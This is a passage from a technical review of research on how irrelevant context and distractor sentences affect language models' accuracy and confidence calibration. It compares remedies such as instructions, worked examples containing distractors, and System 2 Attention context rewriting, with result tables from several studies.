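Most of the evidence on whether this instruction helps models from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Some of these models lose little accuracy to irrelevant information. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b still answered every question correctly with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, so no instruction could have improved their scores on that task.

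Other tasks leave more room for improvement, and prompting has had mixed results on them. Lee and colleagues tested a method they call "prompting" on two small models, though their instruction may differ from the one Shi and colleagues used. Their scores are harmonic means over eleven datasets.

| Distractor | Qwen3-4B, without → with prompting | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without → with prompting |
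|---|---|---|
| Random document | 35.7 → 34.8 | 11.6 → 12.0 |
| Random chat history | 34.8 → 32.6 | 23.0 → 16.7 |
| Hard negatives | 24.6 → 25.0 | 6.3 → 14.4 |

The one large gain, from 6.3 to 14.4, comes almost entirely from the harmonic mean's sensitivity to very low scores. The DeepSeek model's score on the simulated retail service desk rose from 0.8 to 3.5, which alone would have lifted the harmonic mean to about 14. An ordinary average would have risen less, from 26.8 to 33.2, mainly because of two alignment tests, while the score on the airline service desk fell from 22 to 10. With a random document or chat history, the truly irrelevant distractors, prompting made almost no difference or did harm.

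In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested a different kind of added sentence, "Provide a complete explanation," in a much broader experiment. Each of 38 models received 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words, and half of the prompts ended with the added sentence. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models lost accuracy. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode.

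Asking for an explanation is not the same as telling a model to ignore something, but it could have a similar effect if a model that sets out its steps notices that it never needs the passage. The request made the models better at economics problems but no better at dealing with distraction. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 49.1% on the distracted problems and from 55.2% to 62.2% on the clean ones. The gap between clean and distracted problems was 13.1 points with the request and 11.6 without, a difference well within sampling error.

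A prompting remedy can seem to repair the damage from distractors when it actually improves performance in general. The check by Shi and colleagues matters because the only way to distinguish the two is to add the same sentence to a prompt without distractors.

Some prompts encourage a model to use the distractor. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) filled up to 90% of the space available for a prompt with irrelevant Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, which they introduced as context "you may find useful". Out of 56 school maths problems, GPT-4o got 35 fewer right than it did with clean prompts, while OpenAI's o1-preview got two fewer. They tested no version with a neutral introduction or a warning, so the losses could come from the length of the material as easily as from the invitation to use it.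 Many real applications introduce retrieved documents in much the same way, so it would be useful to know how much accuracy a change of wording could recover.

None of these experiments repeats Shi and colleagues' comparison on a current leading model. The best guess is that the instruction would help little with models that lose only a point or two to irrelevant text, and that its effect elsewhere depends on the task.

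### What repeated answers reveal about confidence

Shi and colleagues scored only answers, not confidence, but they sampled 20 solutions for each problem, which allows a rough inference about confidence. With chain-of-thought prompts and no instruction to ignore irrelevant information, the majority answer was wrong on 11.9% of the problems, but the correct answer appeared at least once among the 20 samples for 99.7% of them. So on nearly every error, at least one sample disagreed with the majority, and a confidence based on agreement would have been at most 95%. A user would need agreement to be lower on the errors than on the correct answers, and these figures don't show whether it was.

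Akimitsu's results are less hopeful. Each model answered every version of every problem five times and received a consistency score, with 1 meaning that its answer never changed between runs. When the prompts asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 13 points but consistency only from 0.878 to 0.869. When they didn't, consistency rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.867. On average, the models' answers were about as consistent as before, but many more of them were wrong. This is a slightly unfair test of sampling as a measure of confidence, because Akimitsu turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, and repeated answers then tend to agree anyway.

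Asking for an explanation raised accuracy on the distracted problems by 5.5 points but barely changed consistency, which was 0.869 with the request and 0.867 without it. This resembles remedy A in the worked example, where more answers become right but confidence stays the same.

The models also rated each problem's difficulty. On average, they rated the versions with the irrelevant passage as easier than the clean ones, although they got those versions wrong more often. A difficulty rating is not a probability of being right, so it can't be scored with ECE. Still, the ratings moved in the wrong direction, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that two small models stated higher confidence when given irrelevant passages.

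### Three rules for noisy passages

Liu and colleagues also measured stated confidence under a "noise-aware" prompt, which tells the model how to handle unhelpful material. The prompt first has the model sort the retrieved passages into three groups. A passage is "highly relevant" if it states or strongly suggests an answer, correct or not. It is "relevant" if it shares a topic or keywords with the question but doesn't help to answer it, and "irrelevant" if it shares neither. The model then applies one of three rules and states an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

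The first rule covers prompts with several highly relevant passages. If the passages agree, the model should answer from them. If they contradict one another, it should ignore them all and base both its answer and its confidence on what it learned in training. In one example, the question is which planet Maggie's alien father comes from in *The Simpsons*. One passage gives the correct answer, Rigel VII, while two counterfactual passages name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Given a plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. Under the rule, its confidence should be low unless it learned the answer in training. The rule discards the correct passage along with the false ones. Liu and colleagues accept this on the grounds that the model often can't identify the correct source and should at least not express high confidence.

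Under the second rule, if exactly one passage is highly relevant, the model answers from it. This rule comes closest to an ordinary instruction to ignore irrelevant information. For example, the passage on sourdough bread should not affect the answer to the question about the Paris climate agreement. The rule doesn't help when only one passage suggests an answer and that passage is false.

Under the third rule, the model should rely on its own knowledge when no passage is highly relevant. It should not base its answer on an unhelpful passage or become more confident just because passages were provided.

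### Better level, mostly worse ranking

In the main test, each question comes with three passages, in mixtures that include supporting, counterfactual and unhelpful ones. Liu and colleagues also ran a version with five passages on two of the four datasets, and two versions with real Wikipedia search results, one using BM25, which matches keywords, and the other using Contriever, which compares meanings. Each table cell shows the average with the plain prompt, then the average with the noise-aware prompt.

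| Model | Measure | Three passages | Five passages | Contriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | 0.411 → 0.314 | 0.292 → 0.215 | 0.472 → 0.318 | 0.455 → 0.353 |
| | AUROC | 0.605 → 0.667 | 0.639 → 0.737 | 0.616 → 0.655 | 0.641 → 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | 0.366 → 0.323 | 0.224 → 0.220 | 0.517 → 0.336 | 0.463 → 0.359 |
| | AUROC | 0.730 → 0.697 | 0.771 → 0.697 | 0.615 → 0.632 | 0.655 → 0.651 |
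| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ECE | 0.407 → 0.373 | 0.265 → 0.222 | 0.429 → 0.409 | 0.418 → 0.405 |
| | AUROC | 0.657 → 0.615 | 0.648 → 0.632 | 0.684 → 0.633 | 0.668 → 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ECE | 0.437 → 0.388 | 0.328 → 0.260 | 0.548 → 0.531 | 0.520 → 0.513 |
| | AUROC | 0.654 → 0.571 | 0.617 → 0.551 | 0.609 → 0.556 | 0.606 → 0.548 |

ECE fell in all 16 comparisons, although some of the changes are too small to mean much. AUROC fell in 11 of them, including every comparison for both DeepSeek models. It rose for Llama every time and for Qwen2.5-7B with Contriever. The noise-aware prompt therefore seems to correct the level of confidence fairly reliably, but it more often worsens than improves how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

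Llama's improvement in ranking is less certain than its averages suggest. On the three-passage test, its AUROC rose by 0.157 on the small Bamboogle set, but by only 0.013, 0.037 and 0.041 on the three larger datasets. Those three gains are within or just above the ±0.035 margin of error for each dataset. Because AUROC rose on all four datasets, there is probably a gain, but it is small on the three that contain most of the questions.

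The damage to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is clearer. Its AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.14 on each of the three larger datasets, ending between 0.52 and 0.54. Using its stated confidence to decide which answers to check would therefore be hardly better than checking at random, even though its ECE improved from 0.437 to 0.388.

Such a user might have done better to subtract a fixed amount from every confidence score, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE with almost no effect on its ranking of answers by confidence.

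One likely reason for the poor ranking is that the rules depend on sorting the passages correctly, which small models often fail to do. When Liu and colleagues used the same three rules to generate training data, they threw out every response that misjudged the passages. Among responses in the right format, only about 45% from Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama-based DeepSeek model passed this check, and about a third from the two Qwen-based models. A model that wrongly sees a contradiction will lower its confidence in a correct answer. But sorting errors can't be the whole explanation, because the two Llama-based models passed about equally often, yet their AUROC moved in opposite directions.

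The length limit may have contributed. Liu and colleagues cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model that goes through its passages one by one can easily use that many before it answers. This might help explain why the two DeepSeek models, which write long reasoning, gained least from search results and lost ranking throughout.

A remedy can improve answers and still lower AUROC if it corrects the errors that were easiest to spot. Accuracy figures would help to show whether that happened here, but Liu and colleagues report them only for the plain prompt and the models they trained, not for the noise-aware prompt.

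The same gap makes the fall in ECE hard to interpret. Suppose Llama had been right 50% of the time with the plain prompt, at an average confidence of 91%. Its ECE of 0.314 with the noise-aware prompt could then mean that accuracy rose to about 60% with confidence unchanged, or that average confidence fell to about 81% with accuracy unchanged. Both changes probably contributed, since the rule about contradictions calls for lower confidence and the rule about a single useful passage should correct some wrong answers.

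The prompt did not restore calibration. On the three-passage test, every model's ECE stayed above 0.3, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. Llama's ECE was 0.314, compared with 0.093 when it received only a supporting passage. The comparison is inexact because some questions in the three-passage test have no supporting passage, but the gap is large.

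The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't isolate the effect of telling a model to ignore irrelevant text, because the noise-aware prompt also asks for step-by-step analysis, whereas the plain prompt asks for just an answer and a confidence. A fairer baseline is their prompt that asks for step-by-step analysis without the rules. For Qwen2.5-7B, that prompt had already lowered the ECE from 0.366 to 0.335, so the sorting and the rules account only for the further drop to 0.323. For the two DeepSeek models, step-by-step analysis alone raised the ECE, but adding the rules brought it below the plain prompt's level.

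The averages also combine irrelevant passages with counterfactual ones, which do far more damage to calibration, so much of the improvement could come from the rule about contradictions rather than from anything to do with distractors. Liu and colleagues did not test larger models, which would probably sort passages more accurately and might then get the lower ECE without losing the ranking.

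## Showing the model examples that contain distractors

A worked example can show a model what a solution that ignores irrelevant information looks like, which an instruction to ignore it doesn't do. In the example Shi and colleagues used, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The question is how many apples they have together. The solution finds that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples, adds Elsa's 5 to get 12, and never mentions Liz.

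Their ordinary example is the same problem without the four-word sentence about Liz, and its solution is identical word for word, so comparing the two prompts isolates the effect of that sentence. Nothing in the solution explains that the peaches don't count, so the model has to infer this from their absence. An ordinary example may accidentally teach the model to use every number in a problem, because its own solution does. A model that learns this habit will try to use irrelevant numbers, such as the age of Claire's father.

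### One distractor example on GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues tried the distractor example with code-davinci-002 and the three prompting styles that include a worked solution. In the table, "both" means the distractor example plus the instruction to ignore irrelevant information. The last column gives macro accuracy for the ordinary example, the distractor example and both. Macro accuracy is the share of base problems for which the model answered every variant correctly.

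| Prompt | Clean | Ordinary example | Distractor example | Instruction only | Both | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 6 → 14 → 17 |
| Least to most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 18 → 28 → 28 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 5 → 9 → 12 |

The distractor example alone recovered 19% of the lost accuracy with chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts and 27% with program prompts. Adding the instruction raised recovery to 25% with chain-of-thought, 32% with least-to-most and 31% with program prompts, so more than two thirds of the loss remained even in the best case.

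With chain-of-thought prompts, the example alone adds 4.4 points, the instruction alone adds 5.4, and the two together add only 5.7, so they probably teach the model much the same thing.

Program prompts are different, since the example gained 7.8 points and the instruction only 2.3. A program may show more concretely what to leave out. The one in the example has variables for Elsa's and Anna's apples and none for Liz's peaches. By contrast, a program that the model wrote for the problem about Jessica defined a variable for the age of Claire's father, which the answer didn't need. (Its actual mistake was to subtract six from Claire's age instead of adding it.)

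The gain seems to come mostly from handling distractors better rather than from better maths. Switching to the distractor example changed accuracy by −1.2 to +2.1 points on ordinary GSM8K problems and by +0.3 to +2.7 points on SVAMP, where the largest gain came with program prompts. Some SVAMP problems pair the same information with a new question, which can leave a number unused, so the example may have helped there by reducing distraction too.

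The model also learned to ignore distractors unlike the one in the example. Liz is unrelated to Elsa and Anna, yet with chain-of-thought prompts accuracy rose by 5.3 points when the distractor mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and by 3.6 when it mentioned a stranger. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points for distractors on the problem's topic and by 2.0 for those off it, although it had less room to improve with off-topic distractors.

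The length of the problem made a bigger difference. The example's solution takes two steps. With chain-of-thought prompts, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.8% on two-step problems, but only from 70.8% to 72.4% on longer ones. The instruction, which doesn't demonstrate any particular length, raised accuracy on both groups by just over 5 points. Least-to-most and program prompts showed no such difference, perhaps because they already break long problems into small parts.

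### Four ordinary examples instead of one

More examples usually help a model, so Shi and colleagues also tried the best chain-of-thought prompt then known for GSM8K, which had four ordinary examples, some with more than two steps.

| Prompt | GSM8K | GSM-IC, two steps | GSM-IC, more than two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 60.3 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| Four examples | 66.3 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| One example + instruction | 58.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
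| Four examples + instruction | 66.5 | 79.2 | 70.6 |

The four examples made the model clearly better at ordinary problems, but they didn't help with distractors in longer problems. When combined with the instruction, the examples lowered accuracy on those longer problems by 5.4 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which normally means that a model learns quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. The model isn't being trained here, but it may still copy quirks of the examples in its prompt.

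The evidence for this is fairly thin. Only 40 of the 100 base problems take more than two steps, and the variants of one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the 1.4-point drop without the instruction could easily be chance. The 5.4-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show which feature of the examples the model copied. Four solutions without distractors may strengthen the model's tendency to use every number, or longer solutions may lead it to write more steps, giving it more chances to use the distractor. Testing four examples with distractors would help separate these explanations, but Shi and colleagues report no such test.

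Newer models may be less prone to copying quirks from the examples they are shown. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 two older tests with deliberately misleading examples. In one, every example describes a bet whose result matches the odds, so a model might wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result. The models' accuracy was near perfect in most cases.

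### Eight examples on GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that demonstrations helped much less on GSM-NoOp, whose added clauses seem relevant, like the one about five smaller kiwis. They tried two replacements for the eight ordinary GSM8K examples in their usual prompt.

One replacement was eight solved versions of the same question, with different names and numbers and without the added clause. For the kiwi problem, the prompt would show eight correct solutions, each totaling a different picker's fruit, before the question about Oliver and his five small kiwis. The other replacement was eight different GSM-NoOp questions, each with its own irrelevant clause and a solution that ignores it. These are distractor examples like the one about Liz's peaches.

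| Model | Clean question, ordinary examples | NoOp question, ordinary examples | NoOp question, same question solved eight times | NoOp question, eight distractor examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.2 | 4.7 | 48.3 | 3.1 |

None of the four models gained more than 0.6 points from examples that contained distractors, and Phi-3-medium lost 6.8. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have a deeper reasoning problem that examples can't easily fix.

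Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B gave strange results when shown the same question solved eight times. Gemma 2B normally solves 8.2% of the clean questions, yet here it solved 48.3% of the harder ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this notable but don't explain it. Most likely, these models copied the calculation from the examples and filled in the new numbers. The copied steps don't use the number of small kiwis, so the clause about them would have done no harm. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B are also the only two models in the table that weren't trained to follow instructions. The other two may have followed the new question more closely, including the part they should have ignored.

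This remedy is impractical because someone who already has eight solved versions of a question has little need for a language model to solve another. But it shows that a demonstration can completely remove a distractor's effect if the model follows the demonstration closely enough.

### Why the two studies disagree

Distractors differ in how they relate to the calculation. Liz's peaches are a separate quantity, as are most of the shoe sizes and bus rides in GSM-IC. The clause about small kiwis describes part of the total the model has to calculate, and it seems to call for a subtraction. In another GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question adds that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off, so its answer was too low. An example whose solution ignores the peaches gives a model little guidance about inflation, and eight examples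 with different distractors may not share a pattern that a small model can recognise.

The 2026 retest suggests that some GSM-NoOp clauses are also ambiguous. This can explain wrong answers, but it doesn't explain why distractor examples fail to help. If a reader can't tell whether donated loaves should count, eight solutions that always ignore the odd clause would show that they shouldn't. The models in the table still didn't learn this convention, which gives Mirzadeh and colleagues some support, at least for small models from 2024.

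The studies also used different problems and comparisons. Shi and colleagues included only problems that at least one of their prompts could already solve, so a small change to the prompt might be enough to restore the right answer. They compared one distractor example with one ordinary example, while Mirzadeh and colleagues compared eight with eight. Neither study varied the number of distractor examples. The studies also had no model in common, so their disagreement could simply reflect a difference between code-davinci-002 and the four smaller models.

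### Examples for reasoning models

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from 2025 to see whether more reasoning could make answers worse. The models they tried on GSM-IC kept high accuracy at every reasoning length, so an example containing a distractor would have few errors to correct.

Gema and colleagues found more trouble with a simple counting task. The prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. In their reasoning, the models often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. A distractor example should discourage this habit, but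 they tested no examples on this task.

They did test examples on a different task, predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades, while other facts, such as hours of sleep, are much weaker predictors. These weaker predictors aren't quite distractors, because some may carry a little information, but a model can similarly rely on them too much. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer.

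Eight or sixteen examples, each listing facts about a student and that student's grade, made all nine models more accurate. The examples also stopped longer reasoning from making the predictions worse, except in o3-mini. In their reasoning, the models looked for the example students who most resembled the new one and based their prediction on those students' grades, which may explain the improvement.

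That method suits grades better than word problems. The grade of a student who studies seven hours a day helps predict the grade of another who does the same, whereas knowing the total of Elsa's and Anna's apples doesn't help to work out Jessica's age. The result shows that examples from the same data as the question can correct what a reasoning model treats as relevant. It is weak evidence that one example about peaches would help the same model to ignore an unrelated sentence.

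### What examples do to confidence

Shi and colleagues scored only accuracy, as did Mirzadeh and colleagues. The closest evidence on confidence comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any training. The researchers gave Meta's LLaMA models between zero and eight ordinary examples and used the probability of the answer token as the confidence. The prompts contained no deliberate distractors, and the models are now very old, so the results mainly show what can happen.

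The table shows accuracy and then ECE for the largest model, LLaMA-30B. In SST-2, the model classifies whether a film review is positive, and in AGNews it identifies the topic of a news story. In the other three tasks, the examples include written explanations, and the model writes its own explanation before answering.

| Task | No examples | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.7%, 0.083 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 96.4%, 0.112 | 96.4%, 0.080 |
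| AGNews | 37.0%, 0.261 | 83.0%, 0.043 | 82.1%, 0.049 | 85.5%, 0.047 |
| StrategyQA | 45.0%, 0.204 | 61.9%, 0.154 | 67.2%, 0.161 | 66.5%, 0.152 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.6%, 0.048 | 58.9%, 0.232 | 64.4%, 0.283 | 65.3%, 0.289 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.6%, 0.036 | 56.1%, 0.231 | 64.8%, 0.206 | 66.2%, 0.191 |

Zhang and colleagues say that calibration generally gets worse and then improves as examples are added. SST-2 fits this pattern well, but CommonsenseQA doesn't, because its ECE was still near its highest with eight examples. They also cite earlier work in which ECE fell steadily as examples were added, and suggest that models below 30 billion parameters may behave differently because they do poorly without examples.

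ECE can rise because a model becomes underconfident or because it becomes overconfident. With one example, LLaMA-30B got 93.0% of the SST-2 reviews right, so more than half of its ECE of 0.163 must come from underconfidence, by the same reasoning as for GPT-4o on TriviaQA. The example raised accuracy more than it raised confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model became overconfident. Without examples, its average confidence can't have been above about 0.40, since accuracy was 0.356 and the ECE 0.048. With eight examples, its confidence was probably around 0.94, a rise of more than 50 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 30.

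The written explanations may be part of the cause, because a token's probability also depends on how well it fits the reasoning written before it. The examples taught the model to write explanations, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the explanations.

In a sample of 100 reasoning questions, Zhang and colleagues found that confident wrong answers became more common as they added examples. If examples that contain distractors have the same effect, they would correct some answers but make the remaining errors harder to spot. These studies don't show whether this happens.

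The variety of the examples also matters. On SST-2, the smaller LLaMA-7B had an accuracy of 95.4% and an ECE of 0.064 with eight different examples, compared with 82.0% and 0.111 with one example repeated eight times. Repeating the problem about Liz's peaches eight times would probably be a poor way to teach a model about distractors in general.

### Adding confidence to the examples

A demonstration can also show the model how confident to be. The problem about Elsa and Anna could end with the answer alone, 12, as it does in Shi and colleagues' version, or with "12, 95%". A prompt could also mix right answers at high confidence with wrong ones at low confidence, such as a solution that adds Liz's peaches to the apples and reports "16, 20%". A model should learn different things from these designs, but this is an inference, since none of the studies above tested examples with stated confidences.

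An example that gives only the solution contains no information about confidence, so it could easily have the same effect as remedy A. If a model stated 95% every time, replacing the ordinary example in the chain-of-thought prompt with the distractor example would lower its ECE on GSM-IC from about 0.23 to 0.18 and leave its AUROC at 0.5.

Adding "95%" to a correct answer in an example could teach the model a general level of confidence, but quite possibly the wrong one. It might help an underconfident model, but it would push an overconfident model further toward stating 95%, including on the roughly 23 problems in 100 that it still gets wrong. Such an example can't teach the model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, because it never shows a case that warrants low confidence. If the model used to vary its confidence in a useful way and now copies the 95%, its ranking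 will get worse.

Only the mixed set could teach both level and ranking. Its share of wrong answers suggests how often to be unsure, and the contrast between right and wrong solutions suggests when. But the model might learn how often to be unsure without learning when. Suppose it sees eight examples, six right with 95% confidence and two wrong with 20%, and then gets 77 of 100 problems that contain distractors right. The table compares three ways it might respond.

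| Confidence the model states | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 95% on three quarters of answers and 20% on the rest, at random | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 20% on 12 of its 23 errors and 95% on everything else | 0.09 | 0.76 |

In the middle row, the average confidence of 76% is almost exactly right, but the ECE is worse than if the model had always stated 95%, because most of the low confidence values are on correct answers. The bottom row requires the model to recognise some of its own errors, for example by noticing that its solution used the peaches. The model would still miss errors like the $96 answer to the soap problem, which used nothing from the distractor. And if it notices that it has counted peaches as apples, it could correct the answer instead of just lowering its confidence.

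Wrong examples are also risky because the model may copy the mistake along with the low confidence. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which wrong numbers and equations in examples mattered little, but wrong entities did serious damage. Counting peaches as apples is a mistake about entities, so it may be one of the riskier mistakes to demonstrate.

It also matters which examples have wrong answers. If every wrong answer comes with a distractor and every right answer with a clean problem, the model may learn to lower its confidence whenever it sees a distractor, even one that did no harm. That would break the rule that irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged. A better set would pair two solutions to the same problem with a distractor, one that ignores the peaches and states 95% confidence and one that counts them and states 20%. It would also include clean problems with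 both right and wrong answers. A fair test would measure ECE and AUROC on new problems with and without distractors, and compare the results to those from the same examples with the confidences removed.

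## Having the model rewrite the context

Context rewriting removes the distractor from the prompt, whereas instructions and demonstrations leave it in and try to change how the model treats it. The best-known method, System 2 Attention (S2A), nearly restored a 2023 model's clean accuracy on questions that came with a user's opinion, and also helped on maths problems with irrelevant sentences. The main risk is that rewriting also removes useful text, and later work on filtering and summarising documents suggests that this happens often.

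### How System 2 Attention works

S2A uses the same model twice. First the model receives the user's prompt, x, inside a set of rewriting instructions, and writes a new version, x′. Then it receives x′ alone and writes the answer, y:

x′ ~ LLM(P(x))

y ~ LLM(x′)

P(x) is the prompt with the rewriting instructions around it, and the tilde means that the model generates the text on the left from the text in brackets. The second step does not use the original prompt.

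The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Weston and Sukhbaatar compare a transformer's ordinary attention to System 1, because it spreads weight over much of the prompt and makes words that have already appeared more likely to appear again. This usually helps the model predict text, since a name that has come up once will probably come up again, but it can lead to wrong answers. In one example, they told models that Saratoga is a city in California with many parks, then asked where San Jose's mayor, Sam Liccardo, was born. Three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, answered Saratoga. Given similar sentences about Sunnyvale, all three answered Sunnyvale.

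Repetition can't explain every such error. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) examined factual questions that Llama-2-13B got right without a passage and wrong with one. The passage contained the model's wrong answer 77% of the time when it was a low-ranked search result for the question, but only 37% of the time when it was chosen at random. Removing the passage should help whether or not the error comes from repetition.

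Weston and Sukhbaatar wrote different instructions for different kinds of distraction. When a prompt contains the user's opinion, they tell the model to extract the part that is "unbiased and not their opinion" and to put the background and the question under separate labels. In the second step, they also tell it to answer in an unbiased way. For maths problems, they tell the model to extract what is "related and useful" and, in the second step, just to solve the problem. Someone therefore has to know in advance which kind of distraction to expect.

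In one maths problem, Mary has three times as much candy as Megan and then adds 10 more pieces. Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and the question is how many Mary has. Given the full problem, LLaMA-2-70B-chat treated Max's books as candy, included the 1,000 in its equation and answered 328. With S2A, the model first rewrote the problem without the sentence about Max, then calculated 3 × 5 + 10 and correctly answered 25.

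### What S2A recovered in 2023

Weston and Sukhbaatar ran all their tests on LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which is now very old. The table gives its accuracy on 200 trivia questions, with and without a user's opinion like the one about Johnny Depp. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as correct.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0% | |
| With the user's opinion | 62.8% | |
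| Opinion + instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% | 46% |
| S2A, with the original prompt kept beside the rewrite | 74.5% | 61% |
| S2A | 80.3% | 91% |

S2A scored 1.7 points below the clean prompt, a difference of three or four answers that could easily be chance. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the original prompt didn't help, so S2A's gain probably doesn't come just from having the model write more before it answers.

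On GSM-IC, S2A raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the distractor was on the problem's topic, and by about 12 points when it was chosen at random. A plain instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent gain. Even with S2A, the model missed almost four in ten problems with on-topic distractors, though it would have missed some of them without a distractor too. A sentence about Max's books may be harder to find and remove than an opinion.

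Weston and Sukhbaatar also had the model comment on short arguments after the user had said, for example, "I like this argument." GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each comment from −5 to 5, and the objectivity score was 5 minus the absolute value of that rating, so a neutral comment scored 5. The average was 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 on the clean prompt and 3.82 with S2A. S2A may have scored higher than the clean prompt because it also toned down the arguments. A higher score isn't always better, because a comment that firmly criticises a bad argument loses points.

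### Removing the original text or discounting it

The version of S2A that keeps the original prompt tests whether a good rewrite is enough or the distractor must also be removed. Its second step includes the original prompt, labeled "possibly biased", followed by the rewritten context and question. Accuracy was 5.8 points lower than with the rewrite alone, a drop equal to about a third of S2A's gain.

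The opinion still seems to have swayed some of the model's answers, even though the model had a cleaned version of the question and a warning about the original. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that attention has to be "hard", meaning it excludes irrelevant text completely instead of giving it less weight. The result supports that for this model and for opinions, though it rests on about 12 answers out of 200. The variant that kept the original also left out the request to answer in an unbiased way, but dropping that request from ordinary S2A lowered accuracy only slightly, so the omission can't explain much of the difference.

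Dropping the request also meant that the model's answers were again skewed when the user had suggested the right one, which suggests that some rewrites hadn't fully removed the suggestion. Some of S2A's success therefore seems to come from the request rather than the rewrite.

### What a rewrite can get wrong

The distractor can survive the rewrite because the same model decides what to keep and answers the question, and it may make the same mistake in both steps. For example, a model that would subtract Oliver's five small kiwis is likely to keep the clause about them.

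The opposite mistake is to delete something the answer depends on. If the rewrite had dropped the 10 pieces that Mary adds, the second step would have produced 15, with no sign in the prompt that anything was missing. Weston and Sukhbaatar also saw weaker models make copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem, though they didn't measure how often.

The rewrite can also change the question. When the instructions didn't ask for a separate question, some models wrote out the context and left the question out. In another case, a user asked for a brief comment on an argument that mocked an environmentalist whose proposals would "apparently" solve all energy needs overnight. The rewrite dropped "apparently", which turned the mockery into a plain report of his view, and replaced the request for a comment with questions about the limits of renewable energy. Even an excellent answer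 to those questions could fail to give the user what they wanted. On average, GPT-4 rated the quality of S2A's comments at 4.6 out of 5, against 4.7 for the untreated prompt, so such changes were either uncommon or had little effect on the ratings.

Finally, a rewrite can discard good evidence. When the user had suggested the right answer to a trivia question, S2A did no better than the clean prompt, while the instruction to answer without bias scored 92%. The instruction scored only 38% when the suggestion was wrong. If S2A scores about 82% either way, the instruction does better when more than about 81% of the user's suggestions are right. Deleting opinions therefore helps on a test with many wrong suggestions, but it may hurt an assistant whose user is an expert and usually right.

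A gentler rewrite turns the opinion into a question, so that the model still sees the suggestion but not the user's belief in it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tried 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rephrasing statements as questions reduced the bias toward agreeing with the user by 24%, according to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*. Less agreement doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, since the user is sometimes right.

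### A filter that also loses useful passages

Yoran and colleagues tried a different way to remove irrelevant text, using a second, much smaller model to judge the passage. Llama-2-13B answers each question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once without. A model with 407 million parameters then estimates the probability that the first answer follows from the passage. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise it uses the answer Llama gave without the passage.

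The tests used five question datasets, with either the top Google result or a random passage. The scores below come from a prompt whose solved examples included both high-ranked and low-ranked search results. The metric differs between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No passage | Random passage, without → with filter | Top result, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
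| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 22.0 → 29.4 | 40.6 → 37.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 17.5 → 32.0 | 53.1 → 39.0 |
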